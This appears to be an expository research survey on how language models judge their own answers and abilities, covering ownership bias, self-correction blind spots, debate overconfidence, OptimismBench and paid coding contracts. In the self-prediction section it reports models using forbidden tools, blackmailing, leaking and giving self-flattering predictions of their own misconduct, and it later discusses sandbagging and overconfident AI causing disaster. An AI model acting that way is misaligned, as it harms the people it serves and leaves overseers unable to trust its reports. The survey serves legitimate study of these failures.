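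The plots contain one sign of better discrimination, a group of wrong answers that received almost no confidence in the user's turn but up to 60% in the model's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Self-Attribution Bias*, that models inflate ratings of their own code most when the code is wrong. The remedy may therefore improve discrimination in some cases, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have established only that it lowers confidence scores that were too high.

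### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also leave an error in its own reply uncorrected when it isn't asked how confident it is. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3, and the model objected and gave the right answer. When the model's own reply began with "The answer is 3", the model ended its turn without correcting it.

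Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}.$$

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On one set of mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 88.4% when the error came from the user and 32.8% when it was in the model's own turn. The blind spot is the difference between these figures divided by the first, which is 63%. Dividing by the first figure is meant to leave out errors that the model can't fix.

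The problems came in three sets: 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A; 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1; and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before replying, the average blind spot was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4%. The blind spot also appeared in tests of logic and object tracking.

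Tsui supplied the errors behind these figures, so they do not estimate how often models in ordinary use miss mistakes they could fix. When he presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to fix, though the rest may have been beyond their ability.

The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to keep writing. If the error is in the user's message, the model has to reply and can solve the problem afresh. After a complete answer in its own turn, the most natural continuation is often to stop. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from the model failing to start checking its answer, rather than from judging it favorably.

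Tsui's remedy supports this reading. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. All these tests began with an error, so they didn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Training data may explain the habit of stopping. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in collections of sample replies that developers use for post-training. The typical reply had none in the collections for ordinary chat models, but 30 in one collection generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. He then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it had learned a habit of checking that carried over between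 tasks.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own turn more often than errors from the user. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3 14B averaged 12% accuracy over the three sets with its reasoning mode off and 84% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 87%, so the model could already fix most of the errors.

### Models' predictions of their own behavior

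In both sets of experiments, the model judged an existing answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) instead asked models to predict how they would behave in situations they had not yet faced. They used nine existing behavioral tests, such as one that checks whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. They tested nine models, three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning.

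The researchers first measured how often each model showed the behavior in each type of situation. They then asked the model to predict in how many of 100 similar situations it would show the behavior. A second version of the question asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Some prompts only described the situation, while others included the exact test items.

The table gives the average prediction for "you" minus the average for AI agents in general, in percentage points. A self-flattering difference is negative for bad behavior and positive for correct answers.

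| Behavior | Description only | Exact items |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pushback | −13 | −8 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −32 | −5 |
| Breaking an airline's rules at a customer's request | −6 | −8 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −6 | −11 |
| Asserting something it does not believe, under pressure | −14 | −13 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | −17 | −15 |
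| Handing a customer over to a human | −27 | −5 |
| Answering MMLU questions correctly | +7 | +2 |
| Treating demographic groups differently | +3 | 0 |

Across the six kinds of misconduct, the average shift was −15 points with a description and −9 points with the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final test results, so it does not test a prediction made beforehand.

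A more flattering prediction can be more accurate. From a description, the models predicted almost exactly how often they would choose wrong answers to earn points, but their prediction for AI agents in general was 31 percentage points above their own measured rate. They underestimated their own MMLU accuracy by 8 points and predicted even lower accuracy for AI agents in general. Their clearest self-flattery was underestimating their own use of forbidden tools by 42 points. Most of that error remained when they were asked about AI agents in general, as their prediction was still 35 points too low.

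The predictions contained little information about the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When models predicted from a description, the correlation averaged 0.04 for questions about the model itself and 0.16 for questions about AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the figures were 0.24 and 0.28. Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave a higher correlation with the model's actual rates, 0.35. A model's predictions with the exact items also fitted other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

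Such a result would mean little if all the models behaved alike. On MMLU they nearly did, since the same subjects were hard for all of them. But they differed widely in when they broke the airline's rules, and their predictions were still poor. The models made those predictions from only the start of a long interaction, which may explain part of the failure. The three strongest models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior. Training four models on records of their own behavior improved narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior they were predicting.

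Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, but more favorably when the question is about "you". A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence that it won't. The measured behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior much better, with an average correlation of 0.53.

### Favoritism or consistency with earlier text?

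Ownership bias may be favoritism, where the model rates an answer higher because it treats the answer as its own work. It may also come from a learned habit of staying consistent with the conversation so far, since in most of the text that models learn from, people who have just given an answer go on to stand by it. Differences in quality can't explain the bias in these experiments because the answer stays the same, unlike in tests where a model chooses between its own output and another's. But keeping the answer the same isn't enough on its own to show whether the bias comes from favoritism or consistency.

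Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model infers from having given an answer that it had reason to be confident in it. That inference would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer. On MMLU, however, the researchers wrote most of the answers into the model's turn, and the bias still appeared. This suggests that putting an answer in the model's turn is enough to raise the model's confidence in it, even if the model didn't produce it.

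They also argue that the result is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce, since the models reported less confidence in the user's answer. Their prompts test this only weakly, because the user introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and never claimed to believe the answer. The request for confidence also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may account for some of the gap.

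Tsui's results fit the habit of consistency better than favoritism. He too wrote the errors into the model's turn, and adding one word usually made the model correct them. He also found a direction in the activations of two small models that distinguished an error in the model's turn from the same error in the user's. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more errors in their own turn. But an error in the user's message also comes earlier in the conversation, in a turn that has already ended. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about the error's role in the conversation, not about who wrote it.

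The predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study need a different explanation, because the conversation contained no earlier answer to be consistent with. In a smaller experiment, they asked six models about one another by name. On the forbidden-tools test, every model gave the same flat denial about all six, including itself, so the denial may reflect a reluctance to accuse any named system. The phrase "AI agents in general" doesn't name a system, which could be why models predict more misconduct when asked about agents in general.

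A better test would separate who wrote the answer from whose turn it appears in. Researchers could collect answers from the model and from a different model, match them for correctness, put each in both the model's turn and the user's turn, and use the same wording each time to ask how confident the model is. If confidence depends only on the turn, the bias comes from the answer's role in the conversation. If the model is more confident in answers it wrote wherever they appear, favoritism becomes more plausible, although the model may also be more confident in them because it would make the same mistakes again.

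Another test would add a remark to the model's turn saying that the answer was only a guess. If the model tends to stay consistent with earlier text, it should then give the answer low confidence. If it favors its own work, it should still rate the answer higher than when the same answer and remark appear in the user's turn.

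## Debates in which both models expect to win

Most of the experiments so far compare a model's confidence with a known answer. Without a known answer, researchers can still check two estimates against each other. If exactly one of two debaters will win, their chances of winning must add up to 100%. If debater A puts its own chance at 80% and debater B puts its own at 70%, their estimates add up to 150%, so at least one of them is too confident.

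If A's true chance is $p$, and the two debaters state $c_A$ and $c_B$, their errors add up to

$$(c_A-p)+\bigl(c_B-(1-p)\bigr)=c_A+c_B-1.$$

If A states an 80% chance of winning and B states 70%, their errors add up to 50 points whatever the true chances are, so the test doesn't require knowing them. But the sum doesn't show how much of the error is each debater's. Either one could be right and the other 50 points too high. Estimates that add up to 100% can also be wrong, since debaters who state 90% and 10% pass the test even if the second is the stronger.

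Each debate has one winner and one loser, so half of all debaters win. Over many debates, the group's overconfidence is therefore exactly its average stated confidence minus 50%.

### Sixty debates between ten models

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) studied 60 policy debates among ten models from late 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. After each round, both debaters privately bet from 0 to 100 on their chance of winning.

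The models' average stated chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening round to 83.3% after the closing one, so their overconfidence, measured against the 50% average win rate, grew from 23 percentage points to 33. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning at the same time.

A debater has good reason to become more confident of winning if its opponent argues badly, but the opponent should then lose as much confidence as the debater gains. Their average confidence should stay at 50% however the debate goes.

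In three other set-ups, each model debated a copy of itself, which removed any difference in ability. One side of a motion may be easier to argue, but the average includes both sides, so this doesn't affect it. The table gives the average confidence in each set-up, based on 120 debaters.

| Opponent and conditions | After opening | After closing | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | +10.3 |
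| A copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | +11.1 |
| A copy, after being told the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | +7.1 |
| A copy, with both sides' bets made public | 63.5% | 74.2% | +10.7 |

Telling the models that their chance of winning was 50% removed the initial overconfidence on average, though not in every model. Average confidence then rose during the debate. Two models that started below 50% account for about half of that rise, so some of it may have corrected estimates that were too low. Even so, average confidence was seven points too high by the end.

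Making the bets public hardly changed them, so the models probably weren't trying to intimidate their opponents. But the rules for the bets gave them another reason to state a number they didn't believe. Suppose a debater thinks its chance of winning is $p$ and states $c$. If its penalty is the squared distance between $c$ and the outcome, as in the Brier score, it does best on average by stating $c=p$. If it simply wins or loses a stake of $c$, its expected gain is

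$$pc-(1-p)c=(2p-1)c,$$

and it should bet the maximum whenever it thinks it is more likely to win than lose. The study's betting rule didn't reward honest probabilities, and the paper accepts that strategic betting contributed to the results. The size of the overconfidence is therefore less certain than its direction.

The study also used a jury of AI models to choose winners, but the jury was unreliable, so it is hard to say which debaters had good reason to be confident. The averages above don't depend on who won.

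### Why disagreement lowers confidence in another experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models can lose too much confidence when another model disagrees with them. Their main experiment gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. After it answered, a second prompt told it another language model's answer and accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

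They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to each answer letter, which they had rescaled to match its success rate. They then compared its final confidence in its first answer with the confidence an ideal reasoner would have. If the model starts with confidence $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}.$$

For example, a model that is 80% confident should lower its confidence to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. It shouldn't change its confidence if the adviser's accuracy is 50%, because such advice is no better than a coin toss.

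The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| The adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement. Its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted when the adviser disagreed, compared with 1.1 times when the adviser agreed. An ideal reasoner would switch answers only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77% when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, and if it was below 96% when the stated accuracy was 70%.

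Seeing its first answer made Gemma more confident and less likely to switch. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85% of the time if its answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was shown. In an easier task about even numbers, the researchers replaced its right answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer about 75% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. The effect on switching disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model, which suggests that ownership bias was involved.

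The debates resemble the condition in which Gemma could see its own answer, because debaters can see their own speeches. In that condition Gemma, like the debaters, was overconfident even after disagreement. But Gemma's confidence fell when the adviser disagreed, while the debaters' confidence rose, so a model seeing its own text can explain only part of the contrast.

The two studies also differ in that a latitude adviser with 80% accuracy provides evidence about the answer, while a debate opponent disagrees because it was assigned the other side. The opponent's disagreement alone is therefore no reason for a debater to expect to lose. Only the quality of the opponent's arguments should affect that expectation, and the debater may judge them unfairly or give them too little weight.

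Debaters also had to write another speech for their assigned side before each new estimate, whereas Gemma could change its answer after one message. Writing a case for winning may raise the estimate that follows. The debate study measured confidence by bets on winning, while the Gemma study used the probability of an answer letter. Neither study varied all these features, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. To test the effect of taking part, one could show a finished debate to another copy of the model and ask for each side's chance of winning.

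Kumaran and colleagues also found both effects in GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview was less likely to change an answer it could see, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence without access to its word probabilities.

### The chance of success and the chance of failure

A single model can contradict itself in the same way as two debaters. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave models 60 short scenarios, such as a clothing store that is considering online sales. They asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100. If $s^+$ is the estimate for success and $s^-$ the estimate for failure, the benchmark's score is

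$$s^+-(100-s^-)=s^++s^--100.$$

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They illustrate the method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. These add up to only 85%, so at least one must be wrong. Either estimate could be 15 points too low, or both could be wrong.

The example's score is 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which is labeled pessimistic even though the model rates success as much more likely than failure. A model that gave success 15% and failure 70% would get the same score, because the score depends only on the sum of the two probabilities, not on which outcome is rated more likely.

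By this score, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
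| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama also report the average estimates for good outcomes ($s^+$) and bad outcomes ($s^-$) from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages $s^+$ with $100-s^-$ to give one chance of success.

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Score | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
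| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic, yet on average they rated bad outcomes more likely than good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the most pessimistic score, but its combined estimates are about as favorable as Haiku's. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to high estimates for both outcomes "rather than directional optimism". The same explanation fits most of the other positive scores in the table. Many of these models seem to raise the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions.

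If the debaters had the same habit, it would account for some of their overconfidence, since the bets concerned their chance of winning, but probably not much. The largest score on OptimismBench, +16.6, amounts to about eight points per estimate, while debaters facing a different model were 23 points too confident after the opening round. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. Asking debaters for their chance of losing as well would show how much the habit contributes.

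When a scenario stated the probability, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", the models repeated it correctly and scored zero, so the inconsistency isn't a failure of arithmetic. The scores also depend on the question. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, seven models were asked how strongly they would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. Six had negative scores, including −37.4 for GPT-5.4, although all seven had positive scores when asked for probabilities.

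Post-training can move the score in either direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions. The chat versions scored 6 to 16 points lower in all five Qwen pairs and 15 to 41 points higher in all four Llama pairs. About 40% of the replies from two of the Llama base models were unreadable, so those two comparisons are less certain.

### Optimism about events and flattery of oneself

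Even a valid measure of optimism wouldn't measure self-flattery. OptimismBench's scenarios are about other people, such as a student with an exam or someone trying to keep up an exercise routine. A model could be too optimistic about other people and still judge its own work accurately, or the reverse. When Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario to "you", the result moved by less than two points in both models they tested, but "you" still referred to a person in a story. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, where "you" meant the model and the questions were about its own conduct, its answers became clearly more favorable.

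Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, test for something closer to self-flattery by comparing the model with someone else. They ask a model how likely an abstract person is to face a good or bad situation, then how likely the model itself is to face it. They count it as optimism bias if the model gives itself a higher chance of the good situation or a lower chance of the bad one. However, many everyday misfortunes can't happen to a language model, so a lower estimate for itself may be correct.

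Models might also rate an outcome as more likely because they want it. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested four models for this wishful thinking. They stated the probability of an event, such as a team winning, and varied how much the model or a character it played should want it to happen. When the stated probability was 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7, playing a character, gave an average estimate of 66.5% for a highly desirable football result and 40% for a highly undesirable one. DeepSeek V3 showed a similar bias for Quidditch, the fictional sport from Harry Potter. None of the four models showed the bias when the event was drawing a ball from an urn. In a second experiment with more models, some showed it for urn draws when the prompt told them to consider human biases and described their character as hopeful.

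The models may have avoided wishful thinking mainly because the prompt gave them the probability. OptimismBench's inconsistencies also disappeared when the prompt gave the probability. A debating model has to estimate its own chance of winning unless someone provides it, and it has to judge arguments that it wrote itself.

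## Paid contracts in which overconfidence costs money

In most of the experiments so far, a model lost nothing by overestimating its chances. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how models decide whether to take on work when failure costs money. They first measured how well models predict their success on coding tasks, then offered the models contracts for tasks of the same kind.

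### Estimates before a single attempt

The first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. The researchers showed each task to models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) and asked each model how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, to solve the task in one attempt. They told the model not to solve the task yet, and that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had the model write the code and checked whether it worked.

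The researchers switched off reasoning in the models that have it, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1. Otherwise a model could have solved the task in its private reasoning before giving an estimate that was meant to come first. The results therefore don't show how well these models estimate when they can think first. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't (AUROC above 0.5). The researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four capability tests. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up the ranking, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Claude's AUROC started low, however, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT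 models.

Better coding alone could explain some of the fall in Claude's overconfidence, since the gap between its estimated and actual success rates shrinks when it succeeds more often and its estimates stay the same. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that its judgment improved.

### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. It received nine offers in sequence, each for a BigCodeBench task. In one reply to each offer, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The dollars were fictional, and the model's stated goal was to maximize profit. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results remained in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

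The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. They used the 271 tasks that all the models had solved and the 193 that all had failed, and left out the 676 on which the models differed. Each sequence had nine tasks, and each task could be of either kind, so there were $2^9=512$ possible patterns. The researchers built one sequence for each pattern. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so for these two they replaced any task on which the model's result didn't fit the pattern.

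Half of the contracts at each point in the sequence are within the model's ability, regardless of what came before. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines every contract. A model that could predict its success perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per offer. The tasks the model can do are probably easier to tell apart from those it can't than they would be in a random sample, because the researchers removed the tasks in between. AUROC in this experiment is therefore not comparable with AUROC in the first.

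The table describes how the results changed over the nine contracts for the models that Barkan and colleagues discuss most.

| Model | AUROC | Average stated chance of success | Share of contracts accepted | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | Rose slightly | Hardly changed | Hardly changed | Stayed near zero |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Did not improve | Fell somewhat | Fell to about 50% by the fifth contract | Rose |
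| GPT 4.5 and other Claude Sonnet models | Rose slightly | Fell | Fell | Rose greatly |

More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Several of the smaller models became worse at telling the two kinds of task apart. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%.

It isn't entirely clear how much the best learners lowered their estimates. Barkan and colleagues call the reduction substantial in one sentence of their conclusions and modest in the next. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they wrote that most models reduced their overconfidence only slightly. The models' decisions changed much more than their estimates did.

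### When an overestimate costs money

Suppose a contract pays $r$ for success and costs $c$ for failure, and the model's chance of success is $p$. Its average profit from accepting is

$$pr-(1-p)c=(r+c)\left(p-\frac{c}{r+c}\right).$$

Declining earns nothing, so the model should accept when $p$ is greater than $c/(r+c)$. This threshold is 50% in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, where both amounts are $1.

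Whether an overestimate matters depends on the contract's threshold. The table shows three contracts for a model whose stated chance of success is 70% but whose true chance is 40%.

| Gain | Loss | Threshold | Decision at 70% | Best decision at 40% | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 50% | Accept | Decline | −$0.20 |
| $4 | $1 | 20% | Accept | Accept | +$1.00 |
| $1 | $4 | 80% | Decline | Decline | $0.00 |

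On the first contract, the model wins $1 four times in ten and loses $1 six times in ten, so it loses $0.20 on average. On the second, the same error doesn't affect the decision, because the contract is worth taking even at a 40% success rate. On the third, even the inflated estimate is too low to justify accepting.

Overconfidence therefore costs money when the threshold lies between the true chance and the estimate. Once the estimate is above the threshold, its size makes no difference, so a model loses $0.20 on the first contract whether it estimates 51% or 99%. The loss depends on the stakes and on how far the true chance falls below the threshold. With $100 at risk each way, the same mistake costs $20.

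Overconfidence is harmless in some other cases. A model that has to choose one of several contracts with equal payoffs still picks the best one if it overestimates its chances on all of them by the same amount. An overestimate can also help a model that is too cautious. Suppose a model accepts a $1-for-$1 contract only when it thinks its chance is at least 70%. It will turn down a contract with a true chance of 60%, which is worth $0.20 on average, unless it overestimates that chance as 70% or more. Confidence may also help a model persist with a hard task, but these contracts allowed only one attempt.

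### How profits rose without better discrimination

The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more contracts. To see why this helps, suppose a model is offered 100 contracts and can do 50 of them. It estimates a 90% chance of success on 35 of the contracts it can do and 15 of those it can't, and a 70% chance on the other 50. Its average estimate is 80%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its AUROC is 0.70.

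If this model accepts every contract it rates above 50%, it accepts all 100 and earns nothing. If it accepts only the ones it rates at 90%, it succeeds on 35, fails on 15 and earns $20. Its estimates, overconfidence and AUROC are the same in both cases, and only its threshold for accepting a contract differs.

The model succeeds on 70% of the contracts it rates at 90% and on 30% of those it rates at 70%. If its estimates had matched those success rates, it could have used the ordinary 50% threshold and earned the same $20.

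The example also shows that a model can accept 50% of contracts without choosing well. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached this rate, the same as a perfect predictor's, by the fifth contract. But the model in the example also accepts half the contracts and earns only $20 of a possible $50. To earn the rest, it would have to get better at telling which tasks it can do, and none of the models that Barkan and colleagues single out for higher profits improved much at that.

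Eight earlier contracts may be too few to learn that from. Some of the 193 tasks that every model failed may also have had unclear instructions or faulty tests, which would make failure hard to predict from the task alone. But this wouldn't justify the high average estimates, since a model can lower its estimates after repeated failures without identifying their cause.

### Did the models act on their estimates?

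Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models made approximately rational decisions given their stated chances of success, but did poorly because those estimates were too high. In the first of two checks, they grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far and found the estimate threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. Almost all the decisions fit these thresholds.

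The second check asked whether the thresholds made sense for someone who prefers more money to less. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, $u(w)$, which gives the value a person places on a total profit of $w$ dollars. At the threshold $p_T$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

This can be rearranged to give the value of each dollar relative to the one before:

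$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl[u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr].$$

For every model, the resulting function rose with profit and showed risk aversion. Each further dollar was worth less than the last, so the models would risk $1 to win $1 only at better than even odds. Barkan and colleagues use this risk aversion to explain how a modest fall in a model's estimates could lead it to decline so many more contracts. If many estimates lie just above a high threshold, a small reduction moves them below it.

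The risk aversion supports their main conclusion because, on its own, it would make a model decline too many contracts. A model that still accepts too many must be overestimating its chances, at least if it acts on its stated estimates.

The two checks are weaker evidence that the models acted on those estimates. The second check could hardly have failed, because any threshold between 0% and 100% makes the fraction in the last equation positive, so the function rises whatever the model does. The first check is also easy to pass for models that accept nearly everything. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of 0% fits at least 95% of its decisions.

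The model also gave its estimate and then its decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "85%" may accept the contract because that is the natural continuation. The same tendency toward consistency could explain ownership bias. Asking for the estimate and the decision in separate conversations would show whether they still agree.

The thresholds may not measure a dislike of risk either. A model with a threshold of 75% at every level of profit would value each dollar at a third of the one before, which is an extreme preference when so little is at stake. A simpler explanation is that the models were following the prompt, which told them to decline any contract "on which you're not confident you can succeed". A model might also discount its own estimates when it decides, without changing the numbers it states. Sonnet 3.5's results fit this, since its decisions improved more than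 its estimates did.

Some other evidence suggests that models use their confidence when they make decisions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, replicated an earlier finding that recent models do so on knowledge questions. It also found that the confidence threshold for these decisions varied between models. Two models with the same estimates may therefore make different decisions, and a developer could reduce losses by changing either the estimates or the threshold.

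### Would a more capable system correct itself?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether overconfidence will last as models improve. Some fear that an early, very powerful system could accidentally cause a disaster because it was wrongly confident that a new technology, or a more capable successor, was safe to build.

In online discussions, one critic has argued that a system able to build a more capable successor would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and correct it. On this view, general overconfidence is easy to detect because it appears in many kinds of task, and easy to fix because the system only has to lower its estimates. Building the successor would take a great many decisions about what to try next, so a system that couldn't correct its overconfidence would probably fail.

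The contract experiment gave models unusually good conditions for learning to correct their overconfidence. They received immediate feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the prompt stated that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". The Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 responded to this, but GPT 4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions. More capable models tended to learn more, which gives the critic's argument some support, though Opus 4 was an exception.

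Eight results are also limited evidence, and a good reasoner could still be overconfident after seeing them. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as if it had already seen eight successes and two failures. After four more successes and four more failures, its estimate should fall to 12/18, or 67%. If it had started with the equivalent of 100 results, its estimate should fall only to 78%. The models also saw results only for the contracts they accepted, so declining more contracts gave them less evidence to learn from.

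Each sequence started with no memory of earlier ones, and because reasoning was switched off, the models could not work out a correction before answering. Reasoning might not have helped much, since reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, which used longer coding tasks. These experiments don't show how a system with lasting memory and thousands of past results would behave.

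Lowering every estimate works when the tasks stay the same, as they did here, but the proposed fix is harder to apply when tasks vary. The models in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on reading comprehension, so a system that learned from the puzzles to lower every estimate would underestimate its reading performance even more. It would have to learn a separate correction for each kind of task, and for some tasks the results arrive late or cost a lot to obtain. Several participants in the dispute expect overconfidence to last longest on those tasks. The contracts can't test this, because every accepted contract produced an immediate, clear result.

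Another reply to the critic is that the most successful people are often not the best calibrated. A system might gain more from improving something else, or fixing its confidence might weaken its other abilities. The critic answers that success stories are a biased sample, since we hear less about overconfident people who failed, and that lowering an estimate doesn't weaken other skills.

The contract results give the critic limited support. With experience, GPT 4.5 and the Sonnet models as a group declined more contracts and earned more, without becoming worse at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Several smaller models became worse at this, though the lengthening conversation could be the cause. The models adjusted only to what they saw in the conversation and weren't retrained, so the experiment doesn't test whether training a model to be well calibrated would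 harm its other abilities.

Some also doubt that developers will remove overconfidence just because they could. In the first experiment, overconfidence fell among the Claude models but showed no downward trend among the GPT and Llama models.

Another argument is that overconfidence makes a system's own plans more likely to fail. A system with harmful aims that overestimated its chances would probably act too early and fail, which would warn people. Barkan and colleagues make a related point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model is trying to get exactly 50 of 100 questions right. It answers 50 that it expects to get right and deliberately gets the others wrong. If it can do only 35 of those 50, it scores 35, and evaluators may notice that the score is suspiciously low.

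The contracts partly support this argument, since GPT 4.1 made almost no profit while the models that became more selective earned more. But the contractor bore the cost of its own failures. If each failure on the contract that pays $4 for success and costs the contractor $1 for failure also cost other people $9, a model with a 40% chance of success would still earn $1.00 on average by accepting, while the others would lose $5.40. Its failures would give it no reason to stop, although they might alert the people who lost money.

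This argument and the claim that a system would correct itself also assume that early failures are small enough to recover from. In the experiment, a failure cost $1 and another offer followed. If the first serious failure can't be undone, neither the system nor anyone else can use what they learned from it.

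## Coding agents that predict their own success

Coding agents work in many steps, unlike the model in the contract experiment, which wrote each solution in a single reply. They read files, run commands and edit code before submitting a set of changes, called a patch. Researchers can therefore ask an agent to estimate its chance of success before it starts, while it is working or after it has finished.

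Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates from all three points. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that need large changes, averaging 107 lines across about four files. A patch counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests.

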